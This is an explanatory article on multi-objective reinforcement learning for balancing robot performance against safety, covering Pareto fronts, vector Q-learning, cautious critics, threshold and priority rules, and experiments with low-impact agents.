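# Multi-objective reinforcement learning for safety and performance: coverage sets, policy reuse and changing trade-offs

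## Reinforcement learning with separate rewards for performance and safety

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error from several scores at once. One score might count the work the agent gets done and another the accidents it causes. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single score, so a designer who cares about both has to decide in advance how much work an accident is worth and add the two together. Multi-objective methods keep the scores separate, so the designer doesn't have to fix that trade-off in advance. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) lists applications from drug design to traffic management. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) mentions balancing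 performance against safety as one use.

### One reward

The usual model of such a learning problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the state, meaning everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. For a delivery robot, the state includes its position, load, battery charge and the people nearby. The agent then takes an action, such as driving on, slowing down or waiting. The environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good that step was. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and this rule may leave some choices to chance.

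Good actions often pay off late, so the agent should maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come. In a task without a natural end that sum could grow forever. Designers therefore usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a delivery at the third step counts for 0.81 of a delivery at the first. If the task stops after a set time, γ can be 1 and the return is the sum of the rewards. Because people and traffic vary, the same policy earns different returns on different days, so its value is the expected return, which is the average over very many runs. With one reward, these values rank all policies from a given starting point, and learning is a search for the policy with the highest value.

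Safety normally enters this scheme as a penalty. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot to drive among pedestrians using laser range readings. The robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 0.05 for hitting an obstacle and a penalty of 0.5 for hitting a person, with further terms for keeping a comfortable distance, making progress and moving smoothly. The penalty for hitting a person is therefore ten times the penalty for hitting an obstacle and half the size of the reward for reaching the goal. The robot has other protection, including a mechanism that narrows its range of speeds when an obstacle is close. The 0.5 is a tuning value and not the designers' judgement of a pedestrian's worth, but it still sets a trade-off between safety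 and performance, which the designers fixed before training began.

Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) write in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* that most practitioners find these weights by trial and error, and warn that a small change in them can produce drastically different behaviour once the agent has retrained.

### A reward for each objective

A multi-objective Markov decision process has the same states, actions, probabilities and discount factor. Only the reward differs: at every step the agent receives a reward vector, a list with one number for each objective. A delivery robot might receive (1, 0) when it hands over a parcel, (0, −1) when it causes an incident and (0, 0) otherwise. The minus sign means that a higher number is better on both counts. Adding up and averaging work as before, entry by entry, and give each policy a value vector:

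**V** = E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …]

E is the average over many runs. An agent can learn such a vector from experience much as it learns a single value.

Suppose the robot can choose from six policies, with the expected undiscounted totals for one shift shown below. Under policy A the robot drives fast and cuts corners, and under policy D it stays parked.

| Policy | Deliveries | Minus expected incidents | Score at price p | Best when |
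|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −8 | 10 − 8p | p is below 0.4 |
| B | 8 | −3 | 8 − 3p | p is between 0.4 and 1.5 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 − p | p is between 1.5 and 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | p is above 5 |
| E | 7 | −2.6 | 7 − 2.6p | never |
| F | 4 | −2 | 4 − 2p | never |

Some policies can be compared without deciding how much safety matters. Policy C makes more deliveries than F and causes fewer incidents, so anyone who wants more deliveries and fewer incidents will prefer C. C dominates F, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. No policy dominates any of the remaining five. In the order A, B, E, C, D, each policy causes fewer incidents than the one before it but also makes fewer deliveries. The value vectors of these five policies form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes for which no available policy does better on one objective without doing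 worse on another.

The Pareto front shows only the differences between policies that the objectives measure. Mone and colleagues built a small game in which a submarine trades a treasure's value against the time needed to reach it. They placed the treasures so that policies with neighbouring value vectors set off in opposite directions. If one side of the map were foreign territorial waters, the submarine's owner would care about the direction, but neither objective measures it. An incident count has the same weakness, since a scratched shelf and a bruised child can each count as one incident.

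### Choosing with weights

To pick one policy from the front, somebody has to say how the objectives compare. A utility function is any rule that turns a value vector into a single score according to what the user wants. The simplest is a weighted sum, which multiplies each entry by a weight and adds the results:

u(**V**) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

By convention, the weights are positive and add up to 1. With two objectives, only their ratio affects the choice of policy, so we can replace them with a single number, p = w₂/w₁, which is how many deliveries one avoided incident is worth. Weights of 0.4 on deliveries and 0.6 on safety give p = 1.5. A policy's score is then its deliveries minus p times its incidents, as in the fourth column of the table.

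The penalty ranges come from comparing neighbouring policies. Policy A makes two more deliveries than B but causes five more incidents, a gain of 0.4 deliveries per extra incident, so A is worth choosing only if the penalty per incident is below 0.4 deliveries. The break-even penalty is 1.5 between B and C (three deliveries for two incidents) and 5 between C and D (five deliveries for one incident). These thresholds make tuning a penalty by hand unreliable. Raising the penalty from 0.39 to 0.41 switches the best policy from A to B and cuts the expected incidents from eight to three, while roughly tripling it from 1.6 to 4.9 leaves C as the best policy.

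Policy E beats B only when the penalty per incident is above 2.5 and beats C only when it is below 1.25, so no penalty makes E the best of the three. It comes closest at 1.5, where it scores 3.1 and both B and C score 3.5. Still, E is on the Pareto front, and a manager who allows at most 2.7 expected incidents per shift would choose it from this table, because B exceeds the limit and C delivers less. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example of a mine owner choosing between a site that yields only one mineral, a site that yields only another, and a site that yields some of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it serves more clients, even if no pair of mineral prices makes it the most profitable.

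The robot can get round this by choosing its policy at random for each shift. If it picks B four times out of five and C otherwise, it averages 7.4 deliveries and 2.6 incidents, which is better than E. Hayes and colleagues point out that if such mixing is allowed, the best policies for weighted sums are enough to match every policy on the Pareto front. They add that mixing is not always acceptable, since patients, for example, would probably object to having their medicine chosen at random.

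The number of policies a designer needs to keep therefore depends on what users might want. A coverage set contains at least one best policy for every utility function a user might have. If the designer knows only that users like deliveries and dislike incidents, and rules out mixing policies, the robot needs all five policies on the front. If users are sure to use a weighted sum, a convex coverage set is enough. Here that set is A, B, C and D, which together include a best policy for every possible weighting. It is called convex because, on a chart of deliveries against safety, those four policies are the corners of a boundary that bulges outwards. E is left out because it lies slightly inside that boundary, between B and C.

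### When the weights become known

Whether it is worth keeping the rewards for performance and safety separate depends on when someone can specify the trade-off between them. Hayes and colleagues distinguish six scenarios, extending three from Roijers and colleagues, but for designing an agent, most of them reduce to three situations.

In one, the weights are known before training and stay fixed. Suppose a contract sets the damages for an incident at the worth of two deliveries. The designer can then apply the weights to the reward at every step and train an ordinary agent on the result. Roijers and colleagues give the short proof that this loses nothing:

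**w** · E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + …] = E[**w** · **r**₁ + γ(**w** · **r**₂) + …]

The left side applies the weights to the finished value vector, while the right side applies them to each reward before adding up the results. The two sides are equal because weighting involves only multiplication and addition, so the order makes no difference. The agent trained with a weight of two will find policy C if it learns well. The equality does not extend to other utility functions, such as one with a threshold for "safe enough", because scoring the total reward then gives a different result from scoring each reward and adding the scores.

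In another situation, nobody knows the weights until the agent goes into use. A manufacturer trains the robot, and a warehouse and a hospital later choose different weights. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that has to balance delays against pollution, where the operator pays for pollution with credits whose market price changes constantly. Computing a new plan every day may take too long, but the operator can compute a coverage set once and look up the best member each morning. Sometimes nobody ever states the weights explicitly. Farmers below a dam want water stored for the summer, residents on the lake shore want low water and no floods, and a council has to decide between them. Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives, which is a reason to show the council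 a set of policies with their consequences and let it pick.

The weights may also change while the agent is in use. The hospital might set the weight to 1 at night, which calls for B, and to 3 during visiting hours, which calls for C. Hayes and colleagues cite military purchasing, where governments plan for operations ten to fifteen years ahead and later governments have different priorities. They also describe a harder kind of change, in which an agent that controls traffic treats pollution as one objective until someone looks at a map and finds high levels around a school. The designers then have to split pollution into two objectives and train again, because reweighting the old objectives won't fix the problem.

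A single summed reward is suited mainly to cases where the penalty per incident is known and fixed. Suppose a robot trained with a penalty of 1 learns policy B and estimates its value as 5. If the penalty rises to 3, B scores −1 while C would score 2, but the robot has kept no record of C. It also can't recalculate B's score from the 5 alone, because eight deliveries with three incidents give the same total as five deliveries with none. The robot has to retrain, and until it has, it keeps causing incidents at a rate its owner no longer accepts. A robot that had stored all four policies and their value vectors would only need to recompute four scores. If the penalty is unknown at the start, the engineer has to guess it, and Hayes and colleagues object that this decision belongs to the people responsible for the outcome.

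### The case for a single number

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising reward could account for intelligence as a whole, and that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that weighted combinations miss policies in the position of E, and that an agent which observes only the weighted sum has no basis to prepare for other weights.

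*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that the hypothesis holds exactly when a preference satisfies five axioms, four from the classical theory of rational choice and one about time. For safety, the demanding axiom is continuity. If a designer ranks three outcomes from best to worst: ten deliveries with nobody hurt, no deliveries with nobody hurt, and a serious injury, then continuity requires some probability of injury, perhaps tiny, at which a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as making no deliveries. A designer who would accept no such gamble has a goal that no single reward can express. The paper also shows that maximising one reward under a fixed limit on another can break continuity. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that a single reward that depends only on the current step cannot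 express most multi-objective tasks. This result covers all the tasks one could define, so it does not establish how often the inexpressible ones come up in practice.

A single reward can handle changing weights if the user can say how many deliveries one incident cancels out. The designer can include the current value of this weight, p, in the state and reward the robot with deliveries minus p times incidents. But the designer must still record deliveries and incidents separately to compute the reward, and must train the robot across the whole range of weights it might meet, which is the multi-objective method in different notation. For weighted sums, then, the argument for separate rewards rests mainly on how rarely anyone knows the right weight before training starts.

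## Learning a value estimate for each objective

The delivery robot's value vectors describe whole shifts, but the robot has to choose one action at a time, so it needs a forecast for each action available in its current state. It can learn these forecasts from experience with Q-learning, a standard method that dates from 1989. The forecast Q(s, a) is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

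### The vector update

With a single reward, the agent corrects one forecast after every step. Suppose action a earned reward r and led to state s′. To get a target, the agent discounts its highest forecast for s′ and adds r. The target is usually slightly better than the old forecast because it includes a reward the agent has actually received. The agent then moves the old forecast a small fraction α of the way towards the target.

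A reward vector requires two changes, as Hayes and colleagues explain. The agent stores a vector for each action, and it uses the weights to decide which action in the next state is best:

a* = the action a′ with the highest **w** · **Q**(s′, a′)

**Q**(s, a) ← **Q**(s, a) + α[**r** + γ**Q**(s′, a*) − **Q**(s, a)]

The second line updates every component, and every component uses the same next action a*.

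Suppose an avoided incident is worth two deliveries, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The robot hands over a parcel, which earns (1, 0), and arrives at a busy junction where it has these forecasts:

| Action at the junction | Deliveries | Minus incidents | Score at price 2 | Score at price 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 6 | −3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Drive slowly | 5 | −1 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Wait | 3 | −0.5 | 2 | 2.8 |

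Driving slowly has the highest score at price 2, so the target is (1 + 0.9 × 5, 0 − 0.9 × 1) = (5.5, −0.9). If the old forecast for handing over the parcel was (4.5, −1.9), the new one is (4.6, −1.8). At price 0.4, the robot would plan to drive fast, so the target would be (6.4, −2.7) and the new forecast (4.69, −1.98). The same event lowers the expected number of incidents at price 2 and raises it at price 0.4, because the robot would behave differently at the junction.

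An ordinary learner whose single reward was deliveries minus twice the incidents would have stored 0.7 for this action and updated it to 1.0. The vectors give the same totals, since 4.5 − 2 × 1.9 = 0.7 and 4.6 − 2 × 1.8 = 1.0. With fixed weights the two learners make the same choices, so, as Hayes and colleagues note, the existing proofs that Q-learning converges still apply. Those proofs cover the weighted total, but not how it splits between deliveries and incidents. If two policies tie, as B and C do when an incident counts as much as 1.5 deliveries, the split may never settle because the agent can keep switching between them.

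A table of forecasts is practical only when there are few states. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so it needs a neural network that generalises from similar images. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mossalam, Assael and colleagues, 2016) adapted a standard network by giving it one output for each combination of action and objective, instead of one for each action. It also trained the network for longer, because its method used the value vectors to choose which weights to try next, so the vectors had to be accurate.

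### Why all components must describe one policy

Learning the two numbers separately can produce a pair of forecasts that no single policy achieves. One learner would find the most deliveries possible after each action, another would find the fewest incidents, and the robot would combine the two forecasts using the weights, even though they depend on different behaviour. Over a whole shift, no policy achieves both the best delivery count of 10, which requires policy A's fast driving, and the best incident count of 0, which requires policy D's staying parked.

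This leads to bad decisions. Suppose the robot must choose between a main hall and a side corridor. In the hall it can either race, for (10, −8), or park, for (0, 0). In the corridor it makes five deliveries and causes one incident, for (5, −1). If each incident counts as much as two deliveries, racing scores −6, parking 0 and the corridor 3, so the robot should take the corridor. The separate learners estimate the hall's value as (10, 0), which scores 10, so the robot goes there. Once inside, it can only race or park, so it parks and scores 0 instead of 3.

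Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this approach in Minecart, a simulated task in which a cart digs two kinds of ore from five mines and sells them at a base. The three objectives are the two ores and fuel use. They drew new random weights every 50,000 steps and measured regret, the gap between the best possible weighted return and the return the cart achieved. The separate learners averaged a regret of 0.732 per episode, compared with 0.324 for a single network that applied the vector update with the current weights.

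That network had to relearn its policy whenever the weights changed. The separate learners didn't have to, because the most ore a cart can collect doesn't depend on the weights, but they still did much worse. More training didn't help them. Over the last 250,000 steps, their regret was 0.791, compared with 0.275 for the single network. Abels and colleagues explain that separately learned values work only when one objective far outweighs the others.

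A designer can still use separate networks for deliveries and incidents, as long as both predict the results of the same future actions.

### What a sum loses

Mistakes are also hard to trace from a total, because it doesn't show which objective a value came from. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has destroyed a vase. If it stores only totals, it can report that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451, which explains very little. With separate estimates, it could report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then check whether the robot may have overestimated the risk to the dog, which is an error in a value, or given a harmless bump too much importance, which is an error in the utility function.

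The owner can also rescore a vector when the weight on the second objective changes, which isn't possible with only a total. At a weight of 0.4, (4.6, −1.8) is worth 4.6 − 0.4 × 1.8 = 3.88. But this is the value of the policy the robot learned for a weight of 2, and a robot trained for the lower weight might do better. Finding the best policy for the new weight takes further learning.

### The dispute over a single reward

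In *Reward is Enough*, Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising one cumulative reward, so they expect a solution to the general problem to cover it too. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case. It is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors can handle it, whereas turning a longer vector into one number loses information.

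The reply is correct about information, but a vector alone doesn't tell an agent what to do. The robot at the junction had to know how much each objective counted against the other before it could choose its next action, and it then chose exactly as a learner with a single reward would. In a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Richard Sutton told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". This view is defensible for an agent with fixed, known weights. It is much less convincing when the weights can change, because an agent trained on one weighted sum then has to retrain. Even then, separate rewards help the agent switch at once only if it has already used them to learn policies for the other weights.

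A defender of the single reward can also point to evolution, which selects only for reproduction yet has produced animals with separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. An artificial agent might likewise develop separate internal signals while maximising one reward. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this could happen, and that their practical objections don't refute a hypothesis about what is possible in principle. But they argue that giving an agent separate rewards is easier than relying on it to discover them. This is persuasive for a warehouse robot, whose operator probably logs incidents anyway.

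Abels and colleagues also ran a nearly direct test. Two of their networks took the weights as an input and trained on random samples of past weights, with access to the full reward vectors. One predicted the weighted total, and the other a value for each objective. In Minecart, the network with separate outputs had a regret of 0.288, against 0.338 for the other network, when the weights changed rarely, and 0.278 against 0.435 when they drifted from episode to episode. It also did better in a version of the submarine treasure game. Predicting a separate value for each objective can therefore improve learning itself, at least when the weights vary.

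A designer who knows the user's utility function could instead encode it in the reward. This works perfectly for a weighted sum but is harder for thresholds. Suppose a shift scores its number of deliveries if it has at most one incident, and zero otherwise. How much the first incident lowers the score then depends on whether a second one follows, so the designer can't set a fixed penalty for each. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley say that for rules of this kind the designer has to keep running totals outside the agent, give no reward until the end, and then give the final score as the reward. The robot has to work out from that one number which of its many actions mattered.

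The designer can shorten the delay by including the running totals in the state and giving the change in score as the reward at every step. The fifth delivery then earns a reward of 1, and a second incident after five deliveries earns a reward of −5. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final score. According to Hayes and colleagues, vector methods may also need running totals when the utility is not a weighted sum, so this requirement isn't unique to a single reward. A single reward can therefore express a known rule for scoring one shift. It can't express a limit on the average number of incidents over many shifts, because that average can't be determined from one shift's totals.

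Designers may also know the utility function less well than they think. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. The first study combined the two aims in one reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions and found better controllers. A designer could run the same search with a series of single rewards, so the comparison mainly shows the risk of settling on the first reward that works. Methods that keep the rewards separate also generally need more computation, and the difference grows with the number of objectives.

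### Errors in the value vectors

Q-learning tends to make value vectors too optimistic. Suppose three actions are each worth 3, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 or 4. The chance that at least one estimate is 4 is 7/8, so the highest of the three averages 3.75. Q-learning uses that highest estimate in its target, and the excess spreads to earlier states. In the vector update, the weights determine which errors matter most. If one incident counts as much as two deliveries, underestimating an action's incidents by one raises its score by two deliveries, so the robot tends to pick actions whose danger it has underestimated. A common remedy is to choose the next action with one network and estimate its value with another, so that an error has its full effect only if both networks make it.

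Such errors can ruin a collection of stored policies. One method that Abels and colleagues tested kept a separate network for each useful policy and compared the policies by their predicted values. The method's regret in Minecart was 0.255 when each set of weights lasted 50,000 steps. When the weights drifted continually, no network had time to become accurate, so the method kept old policies with inflated predictions and discarded newer policies whose predictions were more accurate. Its regret was then 0.718, compared with 0.398 for a single network that stored no old policies and 0.617 for the separately learned values.

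Safety estimates are especially prone to error because incidents are rare. If a shortcut causes a collision once in 1,000 uses, a robot has a 37% chance of taking it 1,000 times without a collision, while gathering plenty of evidence about how it affects deliveries. When a collision does happen, an update with α = 0.1 moves an estimate of zero to 0.1 collisions per use, a hundred times the true rate. After 44 more uses without a collision, the estimate falls below the true rate again.

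### Cautious estimates of reward and safety

A common precaution is to train several value networks, known as critics, and use a pessimistic estimate where they disagree. With two objectives, it is not obvious how to be pessimistic. Subtracting a separate margin from each objective's estimate slows learning if the critics that predict more reward also predict less safety, because both values are then unlikely to be low together. Being pessimistic only about the weighted total can leave the safety estimate too optimistic.

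Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026), in *COP-Q*, propose a joint estimate that puts safety first. They use at least three critics, the minimum for estimating how the errors in two objectives vary together. The margin on safety depends only on how much the critics disagree about safety. The margin on reward also depends on ρ, the correlation between the two sets of estimates. In their walking experiments, which gave the objectives equal weight, the formulas come to:

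safety estimate = average − 0.71σₛ

reward estimate = average − 0.71σᵣ(ρ + √(1 − ρ²))

Here σₛ and σᵣ are the standard deviations of the critics' safety and reward estimates. The margin on reward falls by half, from 0.71σᵣ when ρ is 0 to 0.36σᵣ when ρ is −0.41, while the margin on safety stays the same.

Li and colleagues trained four simulated robots to move without falling, and ran each method ten times on each robot. The table gives the average number of falls in 1,000 test episodes, and its last row gives the average correlation during training.

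| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate critics for each objective | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Shared critics, lowest estimate of each objective | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Shared critics, lowest total | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |
| Correlation ρ | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.41 |

COP-Q gained most on the humanoid, where the correlation was most negative, as the theory predicts. The other methods fell in more than nine out of ten humanoid episodes, which suggests that they had hardly learned to walk and that the gain reflects faster learning as much as greater caution. COP-Q showed no gain on the ant, and its advantage over separate critics on the hopper and walker was small compared with the variation between training runs.

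In navigation tasks with a limit on safety costs, COP-Q kept costs below or close to the limit. Two methods with independent margins had almost no safety costs but earned much less reward.

A more serious reservation about the walking results is that the "safety" signal combined staying upright with forward speed, while the "reward" was only the saving in effort. Li and colleagues chose this partly because a signal that only records falls is sparse and makes their method unstable. When they used staying upright alone as the safety signal and moved speed to the reward, COP-Q was no safer than separate critics, and its training was particularly unstable on the hopper and humanoid. With so few falls to learn from, the critics give nearly identical safety estimates, so small errors in measuring their disagreement have large effects. Incident counts are sparse in the same way. Critics trained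 on data without collisions may all predict no danger, and a margin based on their disagreement then offers little protection.

### Measuring policies before anyone chooses

Errors in the value vectors also mislead the people who choose between policies. Suppose the learner estimates that policy B causes two incidents per shift when it really causes three. With a penalty of 2 per incident, B appears to score 4 and beat C, which scores 3. The manager chooses B, which actually scores 2 and causes one more incident per shift than the manager agreed to. Hayes and colleagues therefore recommend that designers run a separate, thorough evaluation of each policy before presenting the set, instead of relying on the learner's value vectors.

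Fresh runs avoid the optimistic bias that builds up during learning, but picking the best of many noisy measurements brings some of it back, so the chosen policy is worth testing once more. The evaluation can be fairly short for frequent incidents. If B's three incidents per shift occur independently, the average over 100 shifts will be within about 0.34 of the true rate 95% of the time. Rare injuries need far more testing. After 1,000 shifts without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 shifts, at the 95% confidence level.

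## Choosing between value vectors: weights, thresholds and priority orders

Even with accurate value vectors, the robot needs a rule for choosing between them. Weighted sums work well with ordinary learning methods but can't express a limit such as "at most 2.7 incidents per shift". Other rules can, but some break an assumption that Q-learning depends on.

### The blind spot of weighted sums

Policy E is never the best choice, whatever weight is given to incidents. On a chart of the six policies with deliveries on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weight sets its slope. The best policy for a given weight is the last one the line touches as it moves towards more deliveries and fewer incidents. E lies just below the straight line from B to C, so the moving line always passes E before it has passed both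 B and C.

The algebra is short. As the earlier mixture of B and C showed, 0.8**B** + 0.2**C** has the same 2.6 incidents as E and 0.4 more deliveries. For any positive weights, therefore,

**w** · **E** = 0.8(**w** · **B**) + 0.2(**w** · **C**) − 0.4w₁

The first two terms are an average of B's score and C's score, which can't exceed the larger of the two. The last term lowers E's score further, so at least one of B and C always scores higher than E.

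Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, describe a care robot with five possible actions, three of which no weights would select. The same thing happens if five actions score (10, 0), (7, 2), (5, 4), (2, 7) and (0, 10) on two objectives. None dominates another, but the middle three lie below the straight line that joins the first to the last, so maximising a weighted sum always selects the first or the last. Residents of a care home may prefer one of the three compromises in the middle.

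### Thresholds

A common alternative is thresholded lexicographic ordering. The designer sets a threshold t for safety, and the rule compares policies in two steps:

1. Maximise min(V₂, t), where V₂ is the safety value.
2. Among the policies that tie, maximise V₁, the number of deliveries.

Because the first step takes a minimum, safety beyond the threshold earns no credit. With the manager's limit of 2.7 incidents from the earlier example, t is −2.7. Policy A scores −8 and B scores −3, while C, D, E and F tie for first at −2.7. E makes seven deliveries, more than C, D or F, so the rule selects E.

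Thresholds can select any policy on the Pareto front. Setting t to a policy's own safety value selects that policy, because any policy that met this threshold and made more deliveries would dominate it, and no policy on the front is dominated.

The rule's drawback is that it treats the trade-off in an extreme way. No number of deliveries makes up for missing the safety threshold, so a policy with 100 deliveries and 2.71 incidents ranks below leaving the robot parked. Once a policy meets the threshold, extra safety counts for nothing, so E would beat a policy with 6.9 deliveries and no incidents. That suits a legal limit better than it suits most people's concern for safety. The designer also has to know roughly what is achievable. If the warehouse became so busy that every working policy caused at least three incidents per shift, the rule would park the robot.

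### Strict priority orders

A designer who doesn't know what is achievable can drop the threshold and rank the objectives instead. The robot then maximizes safety and uses deliveries only to break ties. Among the six policies, this selects D, the parked robot, because it is the only one with zero incidents. A strict order is therefore useful mainly when many policies are equally safe, or when the designer allows some slack in safety.

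Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed learning algorithms for priority orders. Their version of Q-learning keeps a forecast for each objective. In each state, it first selects the actions whose safety forecast is within a small tolerance τ of the best. From those, it selects the actions whose delivery forecast is within τ of the best, then picks one at random. At the busy junction described earlier, the safety forecasts were −3 for driving fast, −1 for driving slowly and −0.5 for waiting. With a tolerance of 0.1, only waiting passes the safety filter. With a tolerance of 0.6, driving slowly also passes, and the algorithm chooses it because its delivery forecast is higher. When the algorithm updates the delivery forecast, it considers only actions that passed the safety filter, so both forecasts describe the same future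 behaviour.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this method converges to a policy that is optimal under the priority order if five conditions hold:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The rewards are bounded.
- Either the discount factors are below 1 or every policy eventually reaches an end state.
- The agent keeps trying every action in every state, and its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace.
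- The tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know that smallest difference in advance. Taken literally, the last condition also excludes exact ties, which are the only cases where a second priority matters, so it presumably refers to actions whose values differ. Skalse and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee that holds for any tolerance τ, which is that the long-run loss on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ). The tolerance is divided by 1 − γ because the agent can use it up again at every step. With γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.01 allows up to 0.1 additional incidents in total, while a tolerance of 0.6 allows up to six.

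A second algorithm in the same paper gradually adjusts the whole policy instead of filtering actions. It improves safety fastest and deliveries more slowly, while requiring safety to stay within a shrinking tolerance of the level already reached. It enforces this by multiplying any shortfall in safety by a penalty that grows as long as the shortfall lasts. Neither algorithm keeps the robot safe during training; their guarantees apply only to the final policy.

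*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that danger by training only on recorded data. It first trains the policy to minimise safety cost, then to maximise reward with a penalty on cost. The penalty rises while the estimated cost exceeds a limit and falls when the cost is below it. A further term keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, since predictions for untried actions are unreliable. Because the second phase accepts any cost up to the limit, the method implements a threshold rather than the strict priority order its name suggests.

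LexiSafe and two of the five methods it was compared with stayed within the cost limit on all 12 simulated running and circling tasks. LSPC-O, the stronger of those two, earned slightly less reward than LexiSafe. On a scale where 1 is a reference maximum, it averaged 0.77 against LexiSafe's 0.79 on five tasks, and 0.54 against 0.61 on the other seven. But LSPC-O used only 15% and 23% of the permitted cost on the two groups, while LexiSafe used 65% and 50%. A user who gains nothing from reducing cost below the limit would prefer LexiSafe, but one who values that extra safety might well choose LSPC-O.

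Yang and colleagues also compared a three-level priority order with a weighted sum in a driving simulator. The order put avoiding crashes first, keeping to a safe speed second and progress last. Their method, LexiSafe, met both safety limits and then improved the reward, while the weighted sum failed with crash weights from 10 to 5,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to weighted sums, because the weight on speed stayed at 1, whereas LexiSafe adjusts its penalties during training.

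Yang and colleagues prove that, if the recordings cover the relevant situations well enough, the policy from the safety phase exceeds the cost limit by at most an amount that shrinks with the square root of the quantity of data. The proof doesn't cover the final policy. They assume that the second phase preserves what the first one learned, and support this assumption with experiments.

### Curves that weigh losses more than gains

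A smooth curve avoids the sudden jump at a threshold while still treating serious harm as disproportionately bad. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested several such curves. The most successful, SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), converts each objective's value x separately and adds the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

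f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ if x is 0 or below

Each additional delivery adds less to the delivery robot's score, while each additional incident subtracts more. The first delivery adds 0.69 and the tenth adds 0.10, whereas the first incident subtracts 1.72 and the third subtracts 12.7. Policy C scores 0.07, just ahead of the parked robot at 0. Policy E scores −10.4, B −16.9 and A about −2,978.

The user doesn't have to specify a weight or a threshold, but the choice of units has much the same effect. If the designer counted every incident as two, the parked robot would score highest. If each incident counted as a tenth, B would. SFELLA therefore has a built-in penalty for each incident, which rises as incidents accumulate, and the designer sets its size by choosing the scale.

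### Experiments with low-impact agents

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) compares several threshold and priority rules with an ordinary single-reward learner. It uses a set of small tests for side effects, meaning damage that an agent does because its reward doesn't mention it. Agents get a second reward for leaving their surroundings undisturbed. An agent loses a point when it disturbs something and regains the point when it undoes the change, so it can't collect points by repeatedly making a mess and tidying up.

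Smith and colleagues reused the four environments. In each, the agent loses one point per time step and earns 50 for completing the task.

- **Breakable Bottles:** the agent carries two bottles along a corridor. If it holds both at once, it may drop one, with a 10% chance on each tile between the two ends. A dropped bottle breaks.
- **Unbreakable Bottles:** the same task, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
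- **Sokoban:** a box blocks the way. Pushing it into a corner is quick but irreversible, while the reversible route takes more steps.
- **Doors:** the agent can walk around the doors in ten moves, go through and leave them open in six, or go through and close them in eight.

A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, includes large penalties for bottles left on the floor, doors left open or a box stuck against walls. Smith and colleagues trained the agents for 5,000 episodes, ran 100 test episodes and repeated the whole process 100 times. The table gives the average hidden scores.

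| Environment | Stage | Equal weights | Threshold on impact | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | training | 1.48 | 1.81 | 6.54 |
| | after training | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | training | 28.76 | 27.09 | 27.99 |
| | after training | 43.70 | 43.63 | 43.64 |
| Sokoban | training | −14.97 | 10.76 | −10.29 |
| | after training | −4.00 | 40.00 | 4.36 |
| Doors | training | −0.47 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
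| | after training | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |

The Doors result shows why equal weights do badly. Closing the doors takes two extra steps, which lose the agent two points, and avoids an impact penalty of only one, so the agent leaves them open. With SFELLA, the agent closes them, because losing two points hardly matters when it already has more than 40, while the first point of impact subtracts 1.72.

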